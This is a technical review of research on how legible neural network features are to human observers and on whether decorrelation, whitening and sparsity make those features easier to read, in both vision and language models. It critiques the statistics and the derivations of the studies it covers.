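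The experiment tested features from sparse autoencoders because individual units are often polysemantic. To find comparable features in every network, Colin and colleagues took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and selected the three features that mattered most to each network's classification of each photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 distinct features per network. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

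In both tasks, participants learned about the feature from a synthetic image and nine photographs with heatmaps. The score for the "where" task compares the heatmap's value at the clicked point of the new photograph with its values elsewhere. If the clicked value is higher than a fraction $p$ of the pixels, and the heatmap's average value is higher than a fraction $p_\mu$, the score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

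If the average value is at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75 and one at the 35th scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but clicks spread evenly over the image would average $0.75-p_\mu/2$, or 0.40 in this example. Neither figure accounts for the fact that a participant who has no idea what the feature is may well click on the main object.

In the "what" task, participants also rated their confidence in their descriptions from 1 to 5. CLIP, which can compare text with images, scored how well each description fitted the parts of the photographs where the feature fired most. Mismatched descriptions and images scored about 0.19. A language model then measured how far different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed. The table gives the median scores for the two tasks, with the "where" scores multiplied by 100, and the average confidence:

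| Network | Trained on | Where | What: fit to images | What: agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

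ViT-B outscored all four foundation models on both tasks. Its lead in the description task held with six other scoring models in place of CLIP, but its lead in the "where" task is less secure. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP.

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for clicking and agreement. Asking people whether they understand a feature is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

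Networks that performed better on visual tasks did not have more legible features. Across the six networks, the rank correlations between legibility and ImageNet accuracy ranged from −0.48 to −0.60. The correlations with performance at labelling the regions of an image ranged from −0.54 to −0.77, and those with performance at telling which patches belong to the same object were close to zero. None was statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and legibility are largely unrelated, but six networks are too few to rule out a fairly strong negative relationship.

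### Concentrated activity and broad categories

Two other properties did track legibility. One is how concentrated a feature's activity is within an image. Colin and colleagues measured it with the Hoyer formula,

$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt n-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt n-1},$$

where $x$ lists the heatmap's values at its $n$ pixels, $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of their sizes and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a heatmap of four pixels, equal activity everywhere gives 0, equal activity in two pixels gives 0.59, and activity in one pixel gives 1. Networks with more concentrated features had higher scores for clicking (rank correlation 0.91), fit (0.99) and agreement (0.82). A plausible reason is that a feature that fires on one small part of an object gives people something definite to point at and name.

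The Hoyer score does not depend on where the active pixels are, so two pixels in opposite corners score the same as two neighbours. Colin and colleagues therefore also measured how well the heatmaps compress, since activity in a few compact areas compresses better than scattered activity. The relationship had the same direction with this measure, but it was significant only for agreement between descriptions.

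This concentration is different from activation sparsity. Activation sparsity can't explain the differences among the five networks of equal size, because the sparse autoencoders allowed 38 active entries per patch in every network.

The result for concentration calls for caution because participants saw heatmaps made by the same method that supplied the measure of concentration, so a network with tighter heatmaps also gave them clearer explanations. Zimmermann and colleagues had also looked for similar relationships among individual units and found almost none. The local contrast of a unit's activity had rank correlations with legibility between −0.24 and 0.14, and units that were active less often weren't noticeably more legible. They compared units within a network and used the forced-choice task, so both results can be true.

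The other property is agreement with people's coarse similarity judgements, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On the THINGS dataset, this agreement correlated strongly with the three legibility scores, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.85. For agreement on fine distinctions, such as those between two species of butterfly, the correlations were between −0.47 and 0.26, none significant. Networks that relied on the same regions of an image as people weren't significantly more legible either.

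This is the most direct support so far for the premise that people can recognise humanlike features, at least if "humanlike" refers to broad categories. It is also consistent with the link Mahner and colleagues found between universal dimensions, human judgements and ease of interpretation.

The statistical evidence is thin, however. With six networks and no ties, an exact test gives a p-value below 0.05 only when a rank correlation reaches 0.89. The correlations for coarse similarity fall just short of that. Colin and colleagues report p-values of 0.03 to 0.04 for them, which match an approximation designed for larger samples. On a second dataset of coarse judgements, the correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 and not significant. Colin and colleagues also warn that properties such as concentration and coarse agreement may vary together, and six networks are too few to separate them. Training on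 labels could cause both, since it directly rewards a network for sorting inputs into categories that people have named.

The comparison is weak evidence about decorrelation because the experiment did not vary it. CLIP's contrastive training comes closest to decorrelation pressure, since it pushes the representations of images away from those of captions that don't belong to them. CLIP's features were less legible than ViT-B's, but it was also trained on different data.

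### Legibility is not low correlation or sparsity

Klindt and colleagues examined the relationship between correlation and legibility more closely, using an automated score in place of human observers. The score for a unit or direction is the average visual similarity of the five photographs that activate it most. For the early layers of ResNet-50, a model based on the same measure of similarity predicted participants' choices in the 2023 experiment moderately well.

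For every pair of units in an early layer, they standardised the two activities, added them, and compared the sum's interpretability score with that of the better unit. Most sums scored lower, as expected if units tend to have separate meanings. But some pairs were uncorrelated and still had a sum that was much easier to interpret than either unit. These pairs are a real-network example of the rotated cat-and-car layer. The readable direction lies at 45 degrees to the two units, and a decorrelation penalty would not push the units towards it because they are already uncorrelated. Correlated pairs did gain slightly more from being added, so correlation carries a little information about legibility.

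Grouping images with similar patterns of activity and using the centre of each group as a direction scored highest among the ways of finding new directions in the layer. It outscored PCA, whose components are uncorrelated, as well as ICA and a small sparse autoencoder. However, the automated score may favour this method, because grouping similar images also tends to produce directions whose most strongly activating images resemble each other.

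Sparsity isn't a reliable guide either. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three types of sparse autoencoder on three vision networks and three sets of images. A language model read captions of image patches that activate an entry strongly, described what they have in common, and used the description to predict the entry's activity on other patches. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Averaged over the nine combinations of network and image set, the results were:

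| Type of autoencoder | Share of entries active | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with an L1 penalty | 50% | 0.26 |
| TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries | 20% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit, which picks entries one at a time | 0.8% | 0.35 |

The sparsest type did best and the one with intermediate sparsity did worst, so the number of active entries doesn't determine legibility. The types also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. A small survey covering two entries compared the language model's scores for 14 images with people's and found a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

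### Sharper saliency maps

Apart from experiments on a network built by repeated principal component analysis, experiments on decorrelation have mostly used substitutes for human observers. *SaliencyDecor*, for example, concerns *saliency maps*, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect a network's output. These maps often look like scattered noise. *SaliencyDecor* argues that when several units carry the same information, the map's sensitivity is spread across them, so removing the redundancy should make the map sharper.

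The method applies ZCA whitening to the units in groups of 64 and trains the network to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{class}}+0.1\,L_{\text{consistency}}+0.01\,\bigl\lVert \tilde Z^{\top}\tilde Z-I\bigr\rVert_F .$$

The classification term penalises wrong answers in the usual way. The consistency term penalises the network if its prediction changes when the algorithm masks the 25% of the image that the saliency map ranks as least important. The last term penalises any remaining departure from whiteness in the activities $\tilde Z$.

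To test whether the cleaner maps were more accurate, *SaliencyDecor* removed pixels from handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset in order of saliency and recorded the network's accuracy. A steep fall suggests that the map correctly identified the pixels the network was using. The area under the accuracy curve was 5,353 for ordinary training, 4,459 for an earlier method that uses saliency-guided masking without whitening, and 3,707 for the full method. If both axes run from 0 to 100, the average accuracies were 54%, 45% and 37%. The earlier method achieved more than half of the full method's improvement without whitening.

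A second comparison, on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, separated the effects on accuracy:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.59% |
| Saliency-guided masking alone | 92.77% |
| Whitening alone | 81.40% |
| Full method | 95.12% |

Whitening alone lowered accuracy by 13 points, while the full method raised it by half a point, so it is hard to credit decorrelation with the improvement. The size of the drop may depend on how the whitening was done, since Chen and colleagues whitened a layer and aligned its axes with chosen concepts without losing accuracy. *SaliencyDecor* reports no masking score for whitening alone, so we don't know whether it would sharpen the maps by itself.

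The masking scores are also hard to interpret. *EvalAttAI* (2023) points out that networks don't learn to handle missing pixels, and that the choice of replacement value can change their accuracy drastically. A network whose accuracy falls more when pixels are missing will therefore get a better masking score even if its map is no better.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) demonstrate the problem in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using a classifier of breast scans. When they blacked out patches in random order, the area under the confidence curve was 0.355, almost the same as the 0.346 for the best saliency map. When they instead removed patches from the network's computation, the area was 0.512 for the random order and 0.336 for the best saliency map. An evaluation of this kind therefore needs a random order as a baseline, which *SaliencyDecor* doesn't include.

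Even a perfect masking score wouldn't show that the network's features are legible. If a layer's features are rotated and the later layers undo the rotation, the output is the same for every image, and so is its sensitivity to each pixel. For example, a network with a cat unit and a car unit has the same saliency maps as one in which rotation has made each unit respond to a mixture of cats and cars. Sharper maps therefore can't show whether decorrelation has made individual units more readable.

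Saliency maps might help people understand a network's decisions, but the evidence is mixed. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies and found that saliency maps sometimes improved people's performance but often made no difference or made it worse. One reason is that a map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's decision, but not which features the network detected there. A map centred on a bird's head doesn't reveal whether the network is using the beak's shape, the colour of the feathers or something no person would notice.

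Müller also found that automated scores for saliency maps typically don't match the results of user studies. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, 2021) reports such a mismatch for people working with an image classifier. Teams that saw the maps did worse than the classifier alone on the difficult task of telling dog breeds apart.

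Asking people what they think of the maps wouldn't settle whether the features are recognisable. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated maps from three differently trained networks on how much they trusted the classification and whether the map gave enough information to understand it. Such ratings can show which maps people prefer, but people also felt confident about DINOv2's features and were comparatively bad at predicting where those features would fire.

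## A network built by repeated principal component analysis

Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, built a decorrelated vision network by running principal component analysis in one layer after another. They tested whether people could recognise its features, how well it predicted brain activity, and whether starting from it helped later training with labels.

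### What one layer does

The network has 11 layers, and each begins with nine fixed filters. Eight are wavelets, short ripples that each respond to edges at a different angle, and the ninth blurs the image. Each wavelet measures an edge with two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the layer keeps only their combined size, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. An edge that gives 3 and 4 comes out as 5, and so does its photographic negative, which gives −3 and −4. This step, a form of rectification, records how strong an edge is but not which side is brighter. The layer then rescales each filter's output to an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

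Passi and colleagues took this architecture from *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023). When trained with labels, the network recognises ImageNet objects about as well as a standard ResNet-18.

The only thing left to learn is how to combine the filter outputs into channels. A colour image has three colour channels, so the first layer has 3 × 9 = 27 filter outputs. The algorithm averages each output over the whole image, which leaves a list $x$ of 27 numbers per image, and computes the covariance matrix $C$ of these lists over 10,000 photographs. The principal components are perpendicular directions $v_k$ of length 1 that satisfy

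$$C\,v_k=\lambda_k v_k ,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along $v_k$. The components with the largest variances become the weights of the layer's channels. For any two different channels,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(v_j^{\top}x,\;v_k^{\top}x)=v_j^{\top}C\,v_k=\lambda_k\,v_j^{\top}v_k=0 ,$$

so the channels are uncorrelated.

The network applies these weights at every position in the image and rescales the vector of channel values at each position to length 1. In the next layer, the nine filters act on all 27 channels, which gives 243 outputs, and the algorithm reduces these to 64 components. In the last layer, it reduces 4,608 filter outputs to 256 channels. It uses no labels or backpropagation, the procedure that sends error signals backwards through a network.

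In the beak-and-feathers example, the two outputs have a correlation of 0.6, so their sum is a component with variance 1.6 and their difference is one with variance 0.4. If the layer can keep only one component, it keeps the sum ("bird"). This preference for variable features follows Hermundstad and colleagues' argument about central vision.

### Why repeating it finds something new

A second component analysis applied directly to the output of the first would find nothing, because the channels are already uncorrelated. Rectifying the channels first creates new correlations. For example, if two channels have the values (3, 3), (−3, 3), (1, −1) and (−1, −1) on four images, their covariance is zero, but their absolute values match on every image. The second layer can compare the strengths of edges and so pick up structure that the covariance of pixels misses. The early channels respond to edges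 and colours, and the later ones to textures, shapes and objects.

Each layer decorrelates its channels but does not whiten them, so each channel keeps its own variance. The next layer's filters then rescale their outputs to equal variance, which removes much of the channels' ranking by variance before the next component analysis. After this rescaling, a component has a large variance mainly when many filter outputs rise and fall together across images. The method therefore condenses redundancy into a single channel, which is close to Barlow's later view that a good code should make the structure of its input explicit.

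The channels are exactly uncorrelated only when their values are averaged over whole images. Two channels can still be correlated at individual positions, and rescaling to a length of 1 makes them more dependent on each other, because one value can then grow only if others shrink.

Passi and colleagues preferred PCA to ICA partly because PCA has a unique solution, while ICA's result depends on its starting point. They also cite earlier work in which groups of principal components, computed from image patches that fade out towards their edges, together span filters like those ICA learns. But axes that span the same space can differ in legibility, as the PCA and ICA versions of word embeddings showed. Passi and colleagues suggest that ICA or a non-negative sparse method might give more interpretable features, but they haven't tried either.

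### Matching clusters of photographs

For the observer experiment, Passi and colleagues ran a million photographs through the network. For each of the 50 highest-variance channels in the last layer, they collected the 48 photographs that produced the highest activity and the 48 that produced the lowest, and split each set into two clusters of 24. On each trial, a participant saw one cluster and picked which of two others it more closely resembled, one from the same set and one from the opposite set. Each channel supplied two trials, one for each set.

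A separate group of people did the task for each of four versions of the network. The numbers below exclude people who failed any of four check trials. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Version of the network | Participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels on a million images | 38 | 0.96 |
| Principal components in every layer, 10,000 images | 35 | 0.87 |
| Untrained | 35 | 0.68 |
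| Principal components in the last layer only | 33 | 0.60 |

Repeated principal component analysis closed about two-thirds of the gap between the untrained network and the one trained with labels, using 10,000 images, a hundredth as many as the labeled training used. No participants did the task with features from a network trained with labels on only 10,000 images, so the experiment can't show which method produces more legible features from the same images.

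People also responded faster to channels with higher variance. The rank correlation between a channel's position in the variance ranking and its average response time was 0.37. Passi and colleagues report p < 0.001, but with 50 channels this correlation has a p-value of about 0.008, which is weaker but still fairly convincing evidence. If recognition gets harder as variance falls, the 0.87 is probably too high as a measure of the whole layer's legibility, because the experiment left out the 206 channels with the lowest variance.

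The task is also a forced choice, so participants could use the elimination strategy that Colin and colleagues measured. The wrong option comes from the opposite end of the channel's ranking of a million photographs, so it should often be easy to reject. Participants would find a channel with dogs at one end and skyscrapers at the other very easy to judge, even though "dogs minus skyscrapers" is as odd a feature as "feathers minus beak". They never had to describe a channel or predict its response to an ordinary photograph. The untrained network's 0.68 is therefore a more useful baseline than 0.50.

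The score of 0.60 is the most informative result about decorrelation, because it evidently shows that decorrelating poor features doesn't make them legible. In that version, the last layer's channels were the highest-variance components of their input, as in the full method, but the ten layers below mixed their filter outputs at random.

Component analysis may even have made the channels less legible, since the completely untrained network scored higher. One possible reason is that a single obvious property, such as how cluttered a photograph is, accounts for much of the variance in random features. Most random channels would then partly reflect clutter, and people would recognise it repeatedly. Component analysis would confine clutter largely to one channel and leave the other 49 with subtler differences. Removing repetition could therefore lower the average legibility score, though Passi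 and colleagues don't test this explanation.

### The missing rotation

An experimenter could isolate the effect of decorrelation by keeping the last layer's components and changing only the axes. A random rotation would make the channels correlated again, because the components have unequal variances. In the example with variances of 1.6 and 0.4, a 45-degree rotation restores the correlation of 0.6. If the components were whitened first, the rotation would mix them but leave the channels uncorrelated.

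If people recognised the whitened and rotated channels as easily as the original components, but the merely rotated ones less easily, the benefit would come from decorrelation. If they recognised both kinds of rotated channel poorly, it would come from the particular axes that principal component analysis finds. If they recognised both well, neither decorrelation nor the choice of axes would matter much, and the benefit would come from the representation as a whole.

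Passi and colleagues ran neither control. In their closest test, they shuffled the numbers within each component before training the network to classify images. The shuffled network learned about as slowly as one that started from random weights. But shuffling destroys the components as well as their axes, so the result shows that the learned components matter but not whether decorrelation does. The test also measured only classification, not what observers could recognise.

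In the AlexNet that Bau and colleagues tested, rotation reduced the number of units that matched a concept. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* reports that rotation increased that number in a ConvNeXt, which has no activation function at the layer's output. The last layer here is more like the ConvNeXt's, because rescaling to a length of 1 treats all directions alike and no later step acts on each channel separately.

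The network trained with labels had no decorrelation penalty, and its training did little to favour one set of axes because its classifier can undo any rotation of the last layer. Its channels still scored 0.96, so almost any direction in a good representation may be recognisable on this task. In that case, repeated component analysis helps by improving the representation, and the axes of the last layer matter much less.

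Guth and colleagues found something similar for accuracy when they replaced the weights of a wide trained network with random ones that had the same covariances, then retrained the classifier. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 92% to 89%, so most of what the network had learned did not depend on individual channels. The same approximation failed on ImageNet at practical widths, which suggests that individual channels matter more when the task is hard relative to the network's size.

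### Predicting brain activity

Passi and colleagues also fitted encoding models to fMRI recordings from eight people who had each seen up to 10,000 photographs. They compared the untrained network with one built from principal components, one trained with labels, and a *hybrid* that started from the components and was then trained with labels.

With only 1,000 training images, one for each ImageNet category, the components alone predicted activity in the high-level ventral stream much better than the untrained network did. The hybrid improved on the components from the sixth layer onwards, and clearly beat training with labels alone. With 10,000 images, the hybrid and the label-trained network did about equally well, so the hybrid's advantage over ordinary training depends on labelled data being scarce. The encoding models used ridge regression, whose predictions don't change when the features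 are rotated, so these results don't show that individual channels resemble anything in the brain.

Training on more images doesn't seem to make the method work better in deeper layers. In *A local unsupervised learning algorithm for building a visual hierarchy*, Passi and Bonner (2024) used a million images, and their network was comparable to a label-trained one only through the fourth layer. In *Rapid unsupervised alignment with the natural image manifold*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2025) describe a version trained on 100,000 images, which was also comparable only through the intermediate layers. Guth and colleagues' analysis of label-trained networks suggests why. In early layers, the principal components of the input captured nearly all the directions that the trained weights used, but in deeper layers the match was worse.

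A different efficient-coding objective also improves brain prediction, but pushes the variances in the opposite direction. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, trained a three-stage version of AlexNet on short artificial videos made by shifting and zooming photographs. At each stage, a small extra network processes the responses, and the algorithm averages its outputs over time to produce one list of numbers per video. Training maximises the sum of the *singular values* of the matrix of these lists, which measure how strongly the lists vary along each direction. If the squares of two singular values must add up to 4, their sum is 2 when the values are 2 and 0, but rises to about 2.83 when both are about 1.41. The objective therefore favours a flat spectrum, as whitening does.

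Yerxa and colleagues' network predicted neurons in macaque V1, V2 and V4 better than a label-trained AlexNet and about as well as an adversarially trained one. A classifier built on its second stage also made errors more like people's than either of those networks did. The two projects used different architectures and brain recordings, so their scores aren't comparable. But it seems a network can become more brainlike whether its objective favours high-variance directions or evens out the variance across directions. Yerxa and colleagues did not test whether people could recognise their network's features.

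### Learning categories from the components

The components also helped supervised training on miniImageNet, a smaller classification task. Hybrid networks reached a given accuracy with fewer images than networks that started from random weights, even counting the images used for component analysis. Passi and colleagues then froze up to five of the 11 layers and trained only the rest. With five layers frozen, accuracy dropped sharply for networks whose frozen layers were random, but only slightly for those whose frozen layers held principal components, which are computed without labels.

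In smaller tests, with 10 to 100 categories and 10 to 100 photographs of each, the hybrid networks always did better than the ordinary ones, though the margin shrank as the number of categories grew.

Passi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that strong classification and brain prediction require supervision. Principal component analysis keeps the directions along which photographs vary most, and these may not be the ones that distinguish categories. Two breeds of dog, for example, might differ mainly along a low-variance direction that the algorithm discards.

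## Whitening and sparsity in language models

According to the argument for legibility that doesn't involve the brain, removing redundancy should leave one concept per unit. Experiments on language models, and on toy models with known features, suggest that decorrelation can help when a sparsity constraint follows it, but does little by itself to produce readable axes.

### What features gain by sharing

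Suppose a layer has two dimensions and has to store three independent features, each either absent (0) or present (1). It can give two features their own axes and ignore the third, or it can store all three along directions 120 degrees apart. In the second case, the network reads each feature by measuring activity along its direction, and a ReLU sets negative readings to zero. When one feature is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the ReLU gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. When two are present, each of those two reads as 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, they cancel and every reading is 0.

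If each feature appears on 5% of inputs, the shared code has an average squared error of 0.004. Ignoring the third feature and always guessing its average gives an error of 0.048. Sharing is better in this example as long as each feature appears on fewer than a third of inputs.

More generally, if feature $j$ has strength $f_j$ and direction $w_j$, the network's reading of feature $i$ is

$$\hat f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j+b_i\Bigr),$$

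where $b_i$ is a constant called the bias. The sum is the *interference* from other features. Since a 2022 study of toy models by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, most accounts have treated interference as noise. On this view, the network spreads the directions apart to keep the noise small and uses a negative bias to cut off the rest.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that this picture changes when features are correlated. Suppose beaks and feathers share one direction, each with length $1/\sqrt2$, so that their overlap is 0.5. When both are present, each reads as 0.5 from its own activity plus 0.5 from the other's interference, which gives the correct value of 1. A feather boa, which has feathers but no beak, would read as half of each. The squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 for separate axes, so *weight decay*, a common training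 penalty on large weights, favours the shared direction.

Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders to compress and reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in chunks of Wikipedia text. With 200 units, the directions for words with related meanings clustered together. This clustering weakened with 800 units, but adding weight decay restored it. The directions for the months formed a circle, and the presence of "December" helped the autoencoder reconstruct "Christmas". The autoencoder barely reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the list, but the surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the chunks that contained it.

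Some overlap between features is therefore useful to the network, and a penalty that removes it may hurt the network. Correlations between inputs also make the way features are packed more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the angles between features in networks trained from different random starts. The angles correlated at about 0.17 across training runs when the inputs were uncorrelated, and at 0.80 to 0.92 under the strongest form of input correlation tested. This weakens the assumption in Liu and colleagues' theory of hidden agreement that different networks pack their features in unrelated ways.

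Weight decay also affects what a sparse autoencoder can later find in a model, at least in vision. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* studied 64 small vision transformers trained on traffic signs. The autoencoders kept reusing the same few dictionary entries when weight decay was below about 0.01, but found a diverse set when it was higher.

### Monosemantic solutions that training can miss

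A network may become polysemantic even when an equally good monosemantic solution exists. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) generated inputs from 512 independent features, each present one time in 64, and compressed them into 64 numbers with a random projection. They trained a network with 1,024 neurons to recover the features. They then presented the features one at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

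Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and a rough calculation shows why such biases work. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/8, and an average input contains eight features. If a neuron is tuned to one of them, the other seven together typically shift its input by about 0.19, while its own feature adds 1 at full strength. A moderately negative bias therefore removes most of the interference and leaves much of the signal.

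Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases near −1 and let them shrink until the neurons began to fire. The networks became highly monosemantic on this task at every learning rate, with comparable loss, although each kept about 65 highly polysemantic neurons. An L1 penalty on activity produced a similar number of monosemantic neurons at its best strength. Both methods control when a neuron fires without penalising covariance.

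The more monosemantic networks did slightly worse than the others when they had 256 to 512 neurons for the 512 features, and slightly better when they had more than 512. Nobody knows whether large language models have more neurons than features. Monosemanticity also depended on the features being rare. Once an average input contained about 128 of them, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. Because the features were independent, the experiment doesn't show what happens to correlated concepts such as beaks and feathers.

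### A decorrelation penalty in preference training

*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* tests the shorter argument on Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It adds a decorrelation penalty to *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The full loss is

$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}+0.0001\,\lVert zz^{\top}-I\rVert_F^2 ,$$

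where $z$ is the normalised activity in one layer and the last term adds up the squared differences between $zz^{\top}$ and the identity matrix.

The justification starts from a linear model, $Z=WX$, in which $X$ holds the features of the inputs, $W$ maps features to units and $Z$ is the resulting activity. If the units are monosemantic, the argument goes, $W^{\top}W$ is a diagonal matrix $D$. With independent features, which the paper writes as $X^{\top}X=I$, it follows that

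$$Z^{\top}Z=X^{\top}W^{\top}WX=D ,$$

so monosemantic units have uncorrelated activity.

Using decorrelation to produce monosemantic units requires the reverse implication, which is false. If $W$ is the 45-degree rotation from the cat-and-car example, then $W^{\top}W=I$ even though each unit blends two concepts. The last step of the derivation also has a gap, because $X^{\top}DX$ equals $D$ only in special cases, such as when all of $D$'s diagonal entries are equal. And if each column of $X$ is an input, $X^{\top}X=I$ means that different inputs are perpendicular, whereas independence between features would concern $XX^{\top}$. Even a repaired derivation would cover only linear models with independent features, but Llama's layers are nonlinear and the concepts in text are correlated.

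The measurements have a similar problem, because the paper's decorrelation score compares inputs rather than units. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activities that two different inputs produce. Suppose two units produce (11, 11), (11, 9), (9, 11) and (9, 9) on four inputs. The units are uncorrelated, but the average score is only 0.007 because the four activity patterns point in nearly the same direction. If two inputs instead produce (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the units are exact duplicates, but the score is 2, the highest possible. Garrido and colleagues' identity links similarity between inputs to similarity between units, but only when the units have zero average and the lengths are suitably fixed.

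The score rose quickly under ordinary DPO and then fell as training continued, and the penalty slowed the fall. The paper also reports sparser activity in deep layers, but it measures sparsity by the variance across units, which would also rise if every unit responded more strongly. To illustrate legibility, the paper lists the words most closely associated with the strongest units in several layers. In the last layer of a model trained on toxic text, these include "killed", "attacked" and "hurt", while those for early layers are word fragments. But the paper lists these words only for a model trained with the penalty, so they can't show that the penalty made the units easier to read.

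The evidence on performance is better. GPT-3.5 judged whether responses avoided toxicity, reframed negative thoughts and avoided telling users what they want to hear. The table averages the percentage of successes over the three tasks:

| Model | DPO | DPO with L1 penalty | DPO with decorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 33.6 | 37.0 | 43.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 55.8 | 52.6 | 64.3 |
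| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 49.2 | 50.9 | 53.0 |

On toxicity alone, the penalty added 12 and 13 percentage points for the two Llama 2 models, but only 1 point for Llama 3. The results depended heavily on which layer received the penalty, and the best layer differed between tasks.

The paper's explanation for the improvement is that DPO overfits when there are few preference pairs, and the penalty makes the model use more varied features. Cogswell and colleagues introduced their decorrelation penalty for much the same reason. This explanation could hold even if the units aren't monosemantic.

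### Whitening before a sparse autoencoder

The case for whitening is stronger when a sparsity constraint follows it. The L1 penalty measures the size of activity, so without whitening it can be low for a unit whose activity is small but not sparse. For example, if activity has a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, a unit pointing in the second direction has a low penalty even if it is active on every input. After whitening, every direction has the same variance, so the penalty is lower for a rarely active unit than for one with Gaussian activity, as in the earlier example with two sources. Minimizing the penalty can then determine the rotation, which whitening alone does not.

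Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, give an example with two sparse sources mixed into two dimensions. They tried 1,024 angles for each of two dictionary directions, more than a million combinations, and scored each combination on its sparsity and on how well it matched the true directions. Only after whitening were the sparsest combinations also the most accurate.

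This use of whitening also avoids the beak-and-feathers problem, at least in principle. It decorrelates the autoencoder's input coordinates, but the dictionary entries can remain correlated. If there are no more concepts than dimensions, whitening places two concepts with a correlation of $\rho$ at an angle whose cosine is $-\rho$. If beaks and feathers have a correlation of 0.6, the angle is 127 degrees. An autoencoder can still give each concept its own entry because the entries' directions don't have to be perpendicular.

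Sarawatula and Klindt trained autoencoders on a middle layer of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They used dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 entries and two kinds of sparsity. ReLU autoencoders used an L1 penalty at three strengths, and Top-K autoencoders kept the 80 or 160 strongest entries. With and without whitening, this makes 40 autoencoders. The average scores were:

| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
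|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Language model's predictions preserved | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Sparse probing with one entry | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removal of spurious cues | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Selective effect on one class | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

*Sparse probing* measures how accurately a yes-or-no question about a text can be answered from the best single entry, averaged over 35 tasks. Whitening improved it by about 7% for both kinds of autoencoder. The last two rows measure disentanglement. One tests whether deleting 20 entries can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. The other tests whether deleting the 20 entries linked to one class reduces accuracy on that class alone. Both scores rose for ReLU autoencoders, by 54%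 and 372%, but neither changed significantly for Top-K.

The 372% increase starts from a score close to zero, and even with whitening the ReLU autoencoders did worse on both tests than ordinary Top-K ones. Whitening also changes the effect of the L1 penalty, which applies to activity in the whitened space, while the reconstruction error applies to the original space. Along a direction with an original standard deviation of $\sigma$, one unit of whitened activity rebuilds $\sigma$ units of original activity. At the same penalty strength, whitening therefore lowers the penalty for representing a feature where $\sigma$ is above 1 and raises it where $\sigma$ is below 1. The whitened ReLU autoencoders may have used a different number of active entries as a result, and some of their gains could come from that. Top-K keeps the number fixed, so its improvement in sparse probing is the clearest evidence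 that whitening itself helps.

Explained variance fell by about 5% in both cases. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that giving every direction equal weight makes the autoencoder use some of its capacity on noise, and they propose combining whitening with denoising.

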